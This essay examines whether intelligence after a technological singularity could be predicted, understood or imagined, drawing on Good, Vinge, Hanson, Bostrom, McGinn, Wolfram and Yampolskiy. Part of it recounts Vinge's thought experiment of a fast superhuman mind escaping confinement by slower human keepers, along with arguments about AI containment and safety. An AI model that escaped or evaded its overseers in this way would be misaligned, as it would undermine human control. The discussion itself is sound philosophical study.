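# Could intelligence after a technological singularity be predicted or imagined?

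## What the claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress. On the usual account, people build a machine somewhat better than themselves at designing machines, and that machine builds a better one. Writers on the subject expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to end in a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Many of them add that people living before the singularity can neither predict nor imagine what comes after it. This claim is logically separate from the claim that a singularity will happen, and it entered the discussion in stages.

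### From von Neumann to Vinge

The best-known early use of the word "singularity" in this connection is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. Together, Ulam wrote, these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later authors often quote it as von Neumann's own. Ulam used quotation marks for the remark just before it, on how the interests of humanity may change, but not for this one. The sentence contains nothing about thinking machines. It also contains nothing about anyone failing to foresee or understand what would follow, and people can foresee the end of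 a way of life.

The idea of machines designing better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, remarked that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could do it better than any human engineer, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was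 docile enough to tell people how to control it.

A machine that is better than everyone at everything is, by definition, better than engineers at engineering, so that step needs no evidence. But the definition does not establish how much better each new machine would be than the last. The second machine might be much better than the first and the third only slightly better than the second, with the gains shrinking until the series stalls. Good overlooks this possibility when he writes "unquestionably", and it is the subject of the later growth equations.

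Good thought that some things about ultraintelligent machines could be predicted and others could not. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its behavior would be partly explained by his own "subassembly" theory of the brain, a modification of an earlier theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. But he asked of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", though in 1959 he had imagined a fair amount of it. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The outcome would be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and he could not say which.

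Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the failure of foresight central to the idea of a singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the human user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected an upheaval because of an analogy with evolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can simulate possibilities in their heads, without waiting generations for solutions to be tested in the world. Vinge argued that entities running such simulations much faster still would differ from us as radically as we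 differ from the lower animals. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches".

Vinge's most quoted image, "an opaque wall across the future", describes a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead. By the 1980s, Vinge wrote, their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to be a matter for posthuman minds. As evidence that the future can't be predicted, this has an obvious weakness, because a novelist needs motives, dialogue and the details of daily life, and a forecaster can manage with far less. For example,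 a forecaster may be quite sure that a burnt city will be rebuilt and still be unable to write a scene set in it.

The more durable part of the essay is a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind, which Vinge introduced while arguing that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few such years the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge called this fast but otherwise human-like mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be. Instead of defining it, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever give a dog's mind, sped up enormously, a single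 human insight.

The reader is meant to answer no, which matters for the claim about knowledge because a weakly superhuman mind would still think human thoughts. We could not keep up with it, but a patient person could follow its notes afterwards. Only a strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that we could not understand at all. The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for a difference in the kind of mind, but it does not show that people stand to a superintelligence as dogs stand to people. Several of Vinge's critics rejected that further premise in 1998.

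Vinge himself thought we could still guess at what lay beyond his wall, and that our best guesses would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He guessed that minds might communicate at bandwidths far above speech, that pieces of ego might be copied and merged, and that self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. Twelve years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, it is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This wording makes unpredictability a matter of degree, which the image of an opaque wall does not.

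### Three schools that do not agree

By the 2000s, people often used the word "singularity" to mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted these meanings into three schools in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
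|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much of it to expect. | Technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can date new inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one can know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
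| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than the smartest humans can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability shoots up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

The core claims support one another. Somebody can consistently believe that change accelerates, that it will produce minds better than ours and that those minds will improve themselves. But the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve of computer power to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon school and the intelligence explosion school. The first holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. The second holds that progress should outpace the old trend once thinking runs at the speed of transistors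 instead of neurons. Yudkowsky spelled out both of these conflicts, and a third follows from his definitions. The claim that ability will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the world after superintelligence, and the strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions.

A popular view holds that machines will improve along a known curve, undergo an intelligence explosion on a known date and then do something wholly unknowable. This view is inconsistent, because anyone who asserts the strong form of the last claim can't justify most of the others.

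The reasoning behind the strong event horizon claim also has a gap. Its standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. *Event horizon thesis*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, makes the general argument that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself, and you are not. The argument is sound, but you might still predict some of a superintelligence's actions, or predict the outcome. Spectators who could not have guessed one of Deep Blue's moves could still bet sensibly on who would win. Similarly, according to LessWrong, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could expect it to achieve them without knowing how.

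Before Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished in 1998 three claims that the word "singularity" might refer to: Verticality, that progress will become extremely fast; Superintelligence, that minds far better than ours will arrive; and Unpredictability, that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third turned out false, we should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, and it is, but the choice of definition can mislead in practice. An author who includes Unpredictability in the definition can seem to have established it merely by showing that superintelligent machines are coming.

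In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and credited Bostrom with first noting the main groupings. Some of the nine describe growth: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the inflexion point where growth begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few if any authors find plausible. Others describe an event: the emergence of superintelligence, a transition to new forms of organization, or a crisis caused by mounting complexity. Only one, the "prediction horizon", is about what people can know. Sandberg attributes it to rapid change *or* superhuman intelligence, which are quite different reasons for being unable to see ahead. He also complained that the word "singularity" leads critics to assume that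 something must become infinite, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

### Four ways of not knowing

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains the singularity's break with the past by comparing it to a black hole, whose event horizon hides everything inside it from outside observers: "we cannot understand or foresee the events that may follow". This quotation groups understanding with foreseeing, but the two should be kept separate. Even the claim about knowledge can mean at least four things.

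An agent's *moves* are unpredictable when an observer cannot say which actions it will take, and its *results* are unpredictable when the observer cannot say what outcome those actions will bring about. Neither kind of unpredictability implies the other. Someone locked out of a flat doesn't know which tool the locksmith will use next, but can predict that the door will open. A roulette croupier spins the wheel and drops the ball the same way every time, but nobody knows where the ball will land.

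Something is *incomprehensible* when humans could not understand it even after seeing it and hearing it explained. There is no undisputed everyday example, because we must partly understand something to describe it well enough to cite. The closest comparison is a dog whose owner has booked a vet's appointment for next week. The dog could not understand the appointment however often the owner showed it the calendar. Finally, something is *unimaginable* when nobody can conceive of it in advance. It may be an experience, such as the taste of a fruit one has never eaten, or an idea. Something unimaginable may still be easy to understand once it exists. A medieval monk would not have thought of a spam filter, but a visitor could explain one to him in an afternoon, starting with letters and forgers.

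Chess shows that one of the four senses can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a strong engine gives up its queen for no visible reason, and a good amateur watching the game does not expect the move. The move is unpredictable to the amateur, but the result is predictable, because the amateur expects the engine to win and it does. The move is also imaginable, because the rules allow a limited number of moves in any position and a beginner could have listed them all. The sacrifice is comprehensible too, because the amateur can play through the possible replies and find that they all lead to mate. Some engine moves may take longer to explain, but we would need experiments to find out how many do and how much longer they take.

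It is just as common to predict something without understanding it. A dog may know that its owner comes home at six without having any idea what a job is. So even if we couldn't understand a superintelligence's reasons, we might still be able to predict parts of its behavior.

Fast growth does not by itself imply any of the four. Bacteria can double every twenty minutes, and their future number is still easy to calculate until the food runs out. The accelerating change school relies on this when it treats a steep, regular curve as grounds for prediction. Speed does, however, leave people less time to notice what is happening and respond. People can also be surprised without any acceleration. Sandberg described a simple model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people cannot tell one low level of ability from another, so they notice nothing until it passes quickly through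 the narrow human range.

To get from speed to any of the four senses of the claim, an author has to add a premise about what is growing, because a curve of computing power doesn't show what the computers will compute. Vinge saw this, so he based his argument on strong superhumanity and treated the fast human-like mind as the lesser case. If the new minds differ from ours in kind, we might not be able to understand their reasons, whatever the rate of growth. People like us running a million times faster would write far more than we could read, but we could still understand what they wrote.

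## Arguments about whether a human mind could understand a far greater one

Vinge argues that we could not understand a mind better than ours in kind, mainly by comparing people with the lower animals. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected short commentaries on this claim, Vinge answered them, and the debate continued on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Philosophers and computer scientists have also made more general arguments about what a human mind can understand. Most of the dispute is about whether we could understand a greater mind, but some replies are about prediction instead.

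### Goldfish, dogs and insects

The argument from animals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A goldfish cannot understand a human being.
2. A superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. Therefore we could not understand a superintelligence.

For the goldfish analogy to show that humans could not understand a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have to exceed us in the same respect that stops goldfish from understanding us. An equally large gap in ability is not enough. Students learn the calculus that Newton helped develop, though he was a far better mathematician than almost all of them.

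Dogs make a better example than goldfish because they live with us and pay attention to what we do. In an essay excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist David Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its metal food can began as rock, or that machines make the white lines it sees in the sky. We might similarly handle a superintelligence's products all our lives without being able to form the ideas that would explain them.

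Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who wrote for the Extropians list, disputed the first premise. He argued that insects' failure to understand us is uninformative, because they probably understand nothing in our sense of the word. He thought it fairer to ask whether they cope with humans as well as they cope with everything else. An insect's instincts amount to a rough model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Butterflies also avoid people, some of whom want to catch them, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around us. Finney concluded that insects predict the parts of human behavior that matter to them reasonably well. By analogy, we might draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans whose mental life was far beyond ours.

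This reply is only about whether we could predict posthumans, since Finney allowed that we might come nowhere near understanding their thoughts. Even its case for prediction is limited. Butterflies' instinct to flee works on people because people are large and move, like the animals that eat butterflies. It doesn't protect them from insecticide or from a plan to pave the meadow. Cockroaches became good at living with us over a great many generations, and we would have no such history with a superintelligence. If we are in the insects' position, we should expect to predict a superintelligence only where it behaves like things we already know.

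### Language as a threshold

Hanson attacked the second premise in his commentary, doubting that minds form a single line on which every creature fails to understand the ones well above it. Our theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish are on the restricted side. They fail to understand us mainly because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything, including other goldfish, and not because we are cleverer.

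Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, admitted that people are slow and have limited, unreliable memories, but he thought that enough of us with enough time could "compute and understand just about anything important". He argued that researchers in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have concepts good enough to describe a wide range of possible minds. If superintelligences are incomprehensible, he reasoned, all this work has missed the important concepts because minds like ours cannot have them. Hanson accepted that we might need new concepts to understand the most successful new minds, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

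One objection is that there may be a second threshold above us that we cannot suspect, just as a goldfish cannot suspect the first. The best answer comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

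Damien Sullivan (1998), another contributor to the list, made the point using the programming languages that Douglas Hofstadter invented for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In BlooP, a program can repeat an operation only up to a limit set beforehand. FlooP removes that limit, which makes it much more powerful. GlooP would be more powerful still, but it cannot exist if the Church-Turing thesis is true. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any FlooP program by hand. Sullivan therefore concluded that if a computer could emulate him, he could emulate the computer, "unless we run out of memory."

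This is awkward for anyone who expects superintelligence to run on ordinary computers. They usually rely on the Church-Turing thesis to show that a computer can do whatever a brain does, so it would be odd for them to hold that the resulting machine does something no Turing machine can. Sullivan did not claim to have proved the two positions inconsistent.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends universality from computation to knowledge, arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any mind can. If another mind surpassed us only in speed and memory, we could make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If it understood things that we could not understand even with such help, Deutsch thinks, we would have to give up the idea that the world is explicable, which he considers no better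 than believing in the supernatural. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues from computational universality that a superintelligence might be enormously faster than we are without belonging to a higher class of machine.

But a person can emulate a mind without understanding it. A clerk can use arithmetic to work out a correct tide table without knowing that the moon affects tides. Someone who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand might likewise get all its answers without knowing why they were correct. Deutsch's claim is about explanation, so it is stronger than the claim about emulation, and the theory of computation doesn't prove it. The best evidence for it is the record of science. People have explained starlight and heredity with brains that evolved for other purposes. However, a record of successful explanations would leave out anything that people are unable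 to explain.

Universality does not make minds equal. Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never produce a far greater intelligence, because no Turing-level machine can create a machine of a higher class. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that a higher class is unnecessary, because mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same one, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it. A questioner whose query Aaronson put to the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly suggested that *g*, the general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, might still be meaningful well beyond the human maximum.

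Chalmers puts mice in the same class as Einstein, but this doesn't undermine Hanson's threshold, because the two are classifying different things. A mouse belongs to Chalmers's class in the sense that a universal machine can imitate its brain. Hanson's threshold concerns the ability to follow a program that someone else supplies. Einstein had this ability, but a mouse doesn't. The threshold doesn't tell us how much a mind on our side of it will understand in practice.

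### Truths that a mind may be unable to reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known version of the opposing view in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to suppose that humans can grasp everything. A property we cannot grasp need not be strange in itself, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

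McGinn's main candidate was the property that links the brain to consciousness. We find consciousness only by introspecting and brain tissue only by examining brains, and he argued that neither method could ever give us the concept that connects them. Chalmers is open to a similar view. He suggests that superintelligent descendants might make progress on consciousness even if it is too hard for humans.

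If McGinn is right, nobody will ever understand how a friend's brain produces her experiences, but we can still understand why she is furious about a cancelled train and guess what she will say to the conductor. So we can be unable to grasp a truth about minds without those minds being incomprehensible in Vinge's sense. To get from McGinn's conclusion to Vinge's, one would have to show that we lack the concepts to understand a superintelligence's reasons, and not just some facts about how it works.

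Wolpert (2022) comes closer to showing this, because he attacks the ability that Hanson relied on. He calls language perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" that people have developed, but stresses how "horribly limited" it is. Since we ultimately formulate mathematics in human language, he asks whether mathematics is deeply limited too. But it is hard to say what the limit would be, because an alphabet of two symbols is enough to write any computer program, including the program of any superintelligence that runs on a computer. If language limits us, it must be because what we can write would be too long or too tangled for us to understand.

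*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) offers a more formal argument. It treats an AI's decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations of them as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to the paper, some AI decisions are therefore fundamentally unexplainable. This conclusion does not follow, because Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statements have no proof in a given system, but not that an AI's decisions correspond to those statements. If a program has reached a decision, there is a finite record of the steps it took, and that record proves that the program would decide as it did. The record may be too long for anyone to follow, but the theorem doesn't concern length. The theorem also applies to the AI's own reasoning, if the AI works from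 a fixed set of axioms, so it gives the AI no advantage over us.

Nobody can refute cognitive closure by experiment, and nobody can give an example of a truth we cannot grasp, because we would have to grasp it to state it. Sullivan, who believed that all thinking beings can comprehend the same things, conceded that he might never find out if he was wrong. Long failure on a problem such as consciousness is only weak evidence of closure, because people have solved other problems after centuries of failure. McGinn's view may therefore be right, but we cannot use it to tell how much of a superintelligence's thinking would be closed to us, which could be anything from a few unimportant theorems to all of it.

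### Explanations that take too long

Even if people can in principle carry out any computation, they have limited time to do so. An artificial neural network with a trillion connections may perform about a trillion multiplications to produce one word. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to check that word. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* makes this practical argument, which is much better than the one from Gödel. People with infinite time might belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence, but because their time is limited, they will fail to understand some of its explanations, much as a machine with a small fixed memory fails on problems that a larger computer can solve.

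An explanation can be far shorter than the thinking that produced it. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. If there were 300 geniuses, that would be 1,500 years of individual work. Someone who read their notes ten times as fast as they produced them would need 150 years to study what the being did in a second. Chalmers says the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog. That may be true of ability, but a physics student can learn how an atomic bomb works in a term, and no dog can, so a gap of this size need not stop us from understanding the results.

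The mathematician and software designer Stephen Wolfram has a theory of when such shortcuts exist, which he presents in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* He calls a process computationally irreducible if, in general, the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Any such process contains "pockets" of regularity, where one can skip steps. Brains rely on these pockets, and we name many of them with words. A larger brain could hold more of them in mind at once. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, whereas an artificial neural network can contain millions of distinct patterns that act like concepts, most of which have no name in any language.

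Wolfram does not think this would put larger minds beyond our understanding. He writes that our general concepts of computation make understanding them more plausible, though the attempt might at first seem like asking a cat to understand algebra. Most higher abstractions do not feel different in structure to him once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning apply to new objects. This is the experience of one person who is unusually comfortable with abstraction, and it covers only the abstractions he came to understand.

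Limited memory is harder to get around than limited speed. An adult can keep about five to seven items in mind at once, according to Wolfram. Paper lets us store more items, but not consider more of them together. If an argument depended on seeing how four hundred things fit together and couldn't be split into smaller arguments, a reader might check every line and never see its point. Wolfram's example of the quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, shows a similar limit on what people can do. People can fly helicopters, but they could not manage quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work, because there was too much to control at once, though the engineers who designed the controllers understood well how a quadcopter flies.

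Groups of people already get around individual limits. In the exchange to which Finney contributed, Sullivan remarked that reportedly no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet firms make them. The chief executives of these firms have ordinary human minds, but their decisions draw on more prior work than any human mind could do. Sullivan wrote that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened. Hanson similarly said that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not.

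No single person understands all of a 747, but many people together do, so a mind too complex for any one person might still be understood by a group. This works for the plane partly because its human designers divided it into engines, wings and wiring, so that each team could do its work without knowing everything about the others. A superintelligence would not need to divide its thoughts in a way that suited people. If it didn't, a thousand specialists might each understand a fragment but be unable to combine what they knew. People could ask it for a version divided into parts they could understand, and it might be excellent at explaining. But a simplified explanation can be true and still leave out what matters, as when a parent tells a five-year-old where babies come from and the child can't tell what is missing.

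An explanation may also come too late. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that the human brain is limited in speed and in the processes it can perform, and that solving a problem may be necessary to preserve the conditions for solving any more. In that case, we may never solve a problem that we can't solve in time. Sullivan expected that people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but that their understanding might be obsolete by then. He compared this to an old processor trying to break a much newer one's codes while the newer one changes them every day. This form of incomprehensibility has the strongest case behind it, because it doesn't depend on thoughts that are alien in kind, and a human-like mind that was fast enough would produce it too.

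### Imagining what it would be like

We can understand something without being able to imagine it, a distinction Bostrom made in 1998. Even if we knew that posthumans would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we could not say what their extremely blissful experiences felt like. In this sense, he granted, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he argued that this would not stop ordinary humans from usefully predicting much of what posthumans do and how they think.

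Bostrom's later essay *Transhumanist Values* describes a large space of possible "modes of being", of which human lives occupy only a small part. Just as chimpanzees cannot appreciate what it is like to have human ambitions, friendships or philosophies, we may be unable to form a realistic sense of what it is like to be posthuman. This seems right, but being completely unable to imagine a creature's experience need not make its behavior much harder to predict or explain. Wolfram estimates that the space of smells probably has several hundred dimensions, compared with three for color, and nobody knows what it is like for a dog to sniff a suitcase. Customs officers can still predict that the dog will find the drugs, and biologists can explain how it does so.

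An idea that nobody has thought of can change what happens, and Sullivan argued that this was what worried Vinge. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, and nobody finds that alarming. Science-fiction writers, he said, expect to be wrong about the future and are in trouble only when they cannot think of any possibilities. Sullivan thought that we could imagine many possibilities, that one of them might come close to the truth without our knowing which, and that whatever did happen would very likely be explainable to us afterwards.

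History supports his last point. Wolfram notes that people discovered universal computation remarkably late, though it is now quite easy to explain. But nobody can fully describe a future idea without already having it, so every future that contains discoveries contains something we cannot now imagine. Ordinary progress produces such ideas too, though a superintelligence might produce many more of them much sooner, and we would then meet more of them in a single lifetime.

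Sullivan conceded one case to Vinge. If human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities that combined and separated as needed, a novelist could not write stories about it. An economist observing the same events might record only a modest rise in national income.

### How far Vinge gave way

Vinge was surprised that the commentators of 1998 mostly accepted that someone could build a mind equal to a human one, and objected instead to his calling superhumans unknowable. In earlier conversations, most people had doubted that anyone could build such a mind. He replied with a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he thought this version was still very credible. Hanson had argued that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly.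 Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument to counter this". He still leaned intuitively toward the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

Vinge also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what a human brain does is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman's conscious part might likewise be no deeper than a person's, with the unconscious rest supplying extraordinarily good intuition. Such a superhuman would resemble Sullivan's chief executive, who has a human mind and a superhuman organization underneath. We might understand its explanations of its reasons and still learn little about where its best ideas came from, as is also true of human mathematicians.

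Hanson wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word", and that it was hard to object much to the milder wording. Hanson agreed that it might be very difficult to envision what our descendants would become if they kept improving their technology for another billion years, but he now wanted an argument that so much change would fit into a few years.

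Less than two weeks later, Vinge returned to the comparison with animals in a message to the list. He wrote that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. The human mind had been flexible enough for past changes in technology, but he doubted that it would be for this one. He agreed, however, that a person who became superhuman along the way would see a receding horizon rather than a wall. On that view, the change would be incomprehensible mainly to people who stay as they are.

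Accounts of Vinge's views also kept the strong wording. In *Vernor Vinge*, Stewart Brand summarized a talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". An interviewer for the magazine Reason described Vinge's subject as a future we may be unable even to imagine. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the philosopher Max More wrote that Vinge used "singularity" to mean change so radical that we cannot conceive of life afterwards. None of these summaries includes a reply to Hanson's argument, but they show that Vinge's readers, and probably Vinge, still found the idea attractive.

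Several commentators thought the strong claim did harm. Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with the remark that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God", and said that this makes people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others to stop analyzing the subject. Vinge answered that if the transition was slow enough for people to influence it, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death". Bostrom argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we could not know how our present actions would affect it, and we would have no reason to try to make it go well.

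These complaints are not evidence against the strong claim, because a belief can discourage research and still be true. The physicist Michael Nielsen made the better objection that a future is wholly unpredictable only if we have no grounds for considering any outcome more likely than any other. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Vinge's arguments for strong superhumanity come nowhere near showing that the future would be wholly unpredictable, and he seems not to have believed that it would be.

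Skeptics could also make the more modest objection that predictions about superintelligence rest on unsupported assumptions. In 1998, Hanson answered skeptics on the list with a paper that derived mathematical predictions about behavior after the singularity. Later that year, Dan Clemmensen (1998) called the paper well written and well reasoned, but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. This is a fair criticism of almost any forecast about such a mind. Forecasters may still be able to answer it by proving some of the assumptions or by showing that some predictions hold without them.

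## What can be proved about predicting a smarter agent

The simplest proof that a smarter agent's moves must be partly unpredictable uses Deep Blue. No club player scores as well as Deep Blue in chess tournaments, but one who could always predict its next move could match its score by playing those moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, turns this into a general rule with two conditions. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, and the predictor must work without a machine. The rule doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a careful ten-year-old can play it as well as any computer. On the second condition, a reader of the entry objected, correctly, that anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second,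 so somebody who examined one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation.

So the argument is about what people can work out in their heads before the machine moves. A spectator with a copy of the program and a faster computer could predict every move, unless the program made random choices. The argument also doesn't show that most moves are hard to guess. When Deep Blue has only one legal way out of check, a beginner can name the move. An observer might predict nineteen moves in twenty and still lose every game to the machine, because the moves they missed decided the games.

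### A proof about superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended this argument from chess to everything a superintelligence might do. By unpredictability he means that people cannot say exactly, and get it right every time, which steps an intelligent system will choose on the way to its goals, even when they know what the goals are. He then argues by contradiction:

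1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as one.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The second step follows from the first only if "accurately" means exactly and every time, so the proof rules out only complete prediction. It shows that any given person would fail to predict at least one of the smarter agent's decisions, but not that they would fail to predict many. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could still do better than chance.

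The argument that anyone who can predict a decision could also have made it assumes that the person worked out the prediction alone. Commuters can use a timetable to predict when trains will leave, but few could have drawn it up. If a superintelligence published its plans and kept to them, people could predict its actions very well without becoming any smarter. Its builders might want this, and the proof gives no reason to think it's impossible.

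The third step assumes that we judge intelligence by decisions alone, regardless of how long they take. If speed also counts, a person who needed a century for each decision might match all of the machine's decisions and still be much less intelligent, so there would be no contradiction. The fourth step assumes that the superintelligence is better than us at the decisions in question, but it may be no better at some, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

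Even with these assumptions, the proof is only about unpredictable moves. It doesn't establish whether people could foresee the results of a superintelligence's decisions, or understand the decisions afterwards. Yampolskiy also discusses the stronger idea that an agent might win by means we could neither invent nor understand, but he relies on analogies for it. One is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. This is a good reason to expect means we cannot now imagine, but it gives little reason to expect means we could not understand, because a child from the tenth century who grew up in the twentieth could have learned to drive a tank.

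Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an agent's actions change an observer's beliefs, and offers the rule of thumb that this surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The rule can't hold in general, because a chess beginner who knows only how the pieces move will find a grandmaster's moves about as surprising as an engine's, though the engine is much stronger. An agent can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches options that humans have trouble exploring, so we might fail to predict its strategies even though ours were better.

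We can often rule out a bad result without knowing what a machine will do. For example, most people can't predict what a pocket calculator will display when they multiply two ten-digit numbers, but they can be sure that it won't unlock the front door. Yampolskiy is therefore wrong to infer from unpredictability that completely safe AI will forever be impossible. A superintelligence would be much harder to vouch for than a calculator because it could do many more things, but the chess argument doesn't show that.

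### Limits that simple programs share

Some older results about computer programs seem to go further. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program as input and runs the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, the second program runs forever, and if it doesn't, the second program stops. Given its own text, the second program would then stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

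In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack. *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) explains that the same difficulty arises when we ask whether a program will print a particular string. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which is easy to check.

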